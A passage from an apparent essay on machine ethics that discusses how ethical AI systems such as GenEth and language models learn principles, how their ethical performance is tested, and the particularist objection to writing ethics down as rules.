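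Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that what a model learns from examples can also depend on its earlier training. They first trained models on documents discussing a specification of how the model should behave. Models that then received identical training on examples could still adopt different values if the earlier documents had discussed different specifications.

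These results are relevant to any system that learns ethics from verdicts, since the same verdicts can fit several principles. GenEth displays the principle it has learned, so an ethicist can reject it. A developer who trains a language model can only influence which principle the model learns and then test its behaviour. However, a language model can respond to a situation described in ordinary words, while someone has to turn the situation into numbers before GenEth can assess it.

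### What the tests measure

In their survey, Zhong and colleagues separate tests of a system's computational efficiency from tests of its ethical performance. They also distinguish normative standards, based on what is right, from descriptive ones, based on how people judge. A system can do well by one standard and badly by the other. For example, a strict utilitarian program should push the man off the footbridge, though many people would condemn it for doing so.

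Nallur's *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) found no consensus on which ethical theory suits which domain or which technique suits which theory, and described objective validation as an unresolved problem. Even identifying the theory a system implements can be hard. When Tolmeijer and colleagues classified 48 ethical machines, two philosophers and a computer scientist couldn't agree on the theory behind four of the papers after several rounds of discussion. The number of implementations has kept growing, and Krah and Tröschel's *Trends and challenges in machine ethics* (2026) is an updated survey of them.

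Researchers most often test a system on moral dilemmas. LaCroix calls it a category mistake to treat one answer to a dilemma as correct, because philosophers design dilemmas to have no clear solution and use them to find out which features of a situation affect people's intuitions. The argument is strong against a benchmark that rewards agreement with a survey, but it doesn't apply to using a dilemma to check an implementation. If a program is supposed to apply the doctrine of double effect and it permits pushing the man off the footbridge, either the program or its model of the case probably contains a mistake, whether or not the doctrine is right.

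Dilemmas also skip the steps where many failures begin. LaCroix recalls the self-driving car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 as she walked her bicycle across the road. Its software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a person or another object, and did not account for pedestrians outside a crossing. A trolley problem would not have revealed these faults, because it specifies exactly who is on the track.

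Tests of language models have a similar gap. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 and concluded that evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgements of carefully prepared scenarios. Whoever prepares a scenario has usually already picked out the relevant facts, which an assistant at work has to notice among many irrelevant ones.

Comparing a system with experts avoids some problems of a popular survey, but GenEth's test shows how much the result depends on the test's design. A more convincing test would use only new cases and ethicists from outside the project, and report how often the ethicists agreed with each other. Anderson and Anderson suggest improving their result by rewording the questions so that the ethically relevant features stand out more. That might remove misunderstandings, but it would make the test easier by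 pointing the ethicists to the features GenEth uses.

Simulations can test thousands of situations without endangering anyone, but they can't reveal a harm that their designers left out. In *Artificial Moral Agents*, Reiter, Norman and colleagues report that researchers generally test prototypes in controlled environments, without the unexpected moral problems of real life. Even MoralityGym's 98 environments are all variations on the trolley problem. User studies can measure whether people understand or accept a system, or whether developers can use it, as in the seven-expert test of moral constraints, but none of these results shows that the system's values are good. Model checking can cover every situation in a model, but it doesn't test whether the required behaviour is right.

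### Can anyone write ethics down?

Particularists doubt that any set of general rules can capture morality. As Zhong and colleagues summarise the view, moral theories are only rules of thumb, and people have to judge each situation separately. Particularists often argue that the same feature can count for one action and against another. Pleasure is usually a reason to do something, but a bully's pleasure makes the bullying worse.

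GenEth is vulnerable to this argument because each of its duties is either always to maximise a feature or always to minimise it. An ethicist could respond by splitting pleasure into innocent and cruel pleasure. This works if the splitting eventually stops. If every new case needs another feature or clause, the principle becomes a list of past cases that gives no guidance on the next one. In the driving example, the principle grew from one clause after the first case to five after the sixth, with the third case adding none. Six cases are too few to show whether the growth would level off.

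Reiter and colleagues describe two related objections. Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins argue that people will never universally agree on which ethical theory to program. Amanda Sharkey argues that calling machines' decisions ethical makes no sense because machines don't really care about human lives. Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan reply that such problems make moral machines harder to build but not impossible. They argue that people also disagree about moral decisions, so we should judge the machines by their consequences. This answers the demand for universal agreement well but is less effective against particularism, because somebody still has to decide which consequences are better, and a particularist will doubt that any general rule can determine this.

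Anderson and Anderson would limit what machines decide. They think we are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat each other, and they would leave contested decisions to people. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that keeping a machine from acting is also a moral decision, and that it gives up the machine's benefits. Self-driving cars, for example, could prevent accidents. This loss is smallest when a person is available to take over. A robot can call a nurse if it is unsure whether to remind a patient about a pill again, but there is no time to consult anyone when a car is about to crash.

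Language models can judge a new case without applying a written formula. This might seem to suit particularists, but it makes the models' judgement harder to check in advance. Kutasov and colleagues found that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than examples of good behaviour alone. A particularist can accept this, because rules of thumb are also useful for teaching.

The particularist objection has less force for a robot with a narrow job. A medication robot meets far fewer kinds of situation than a person, and its designers can write rules for the common ones and have it call a nurse about the rest. But recognising the exceptions is difficult. If a patient refuses a pill because a doctor changed the prescription that morning, and the robot's model has no variable for changed prescriptions, the robot will treat the case as an ordinary refusal.
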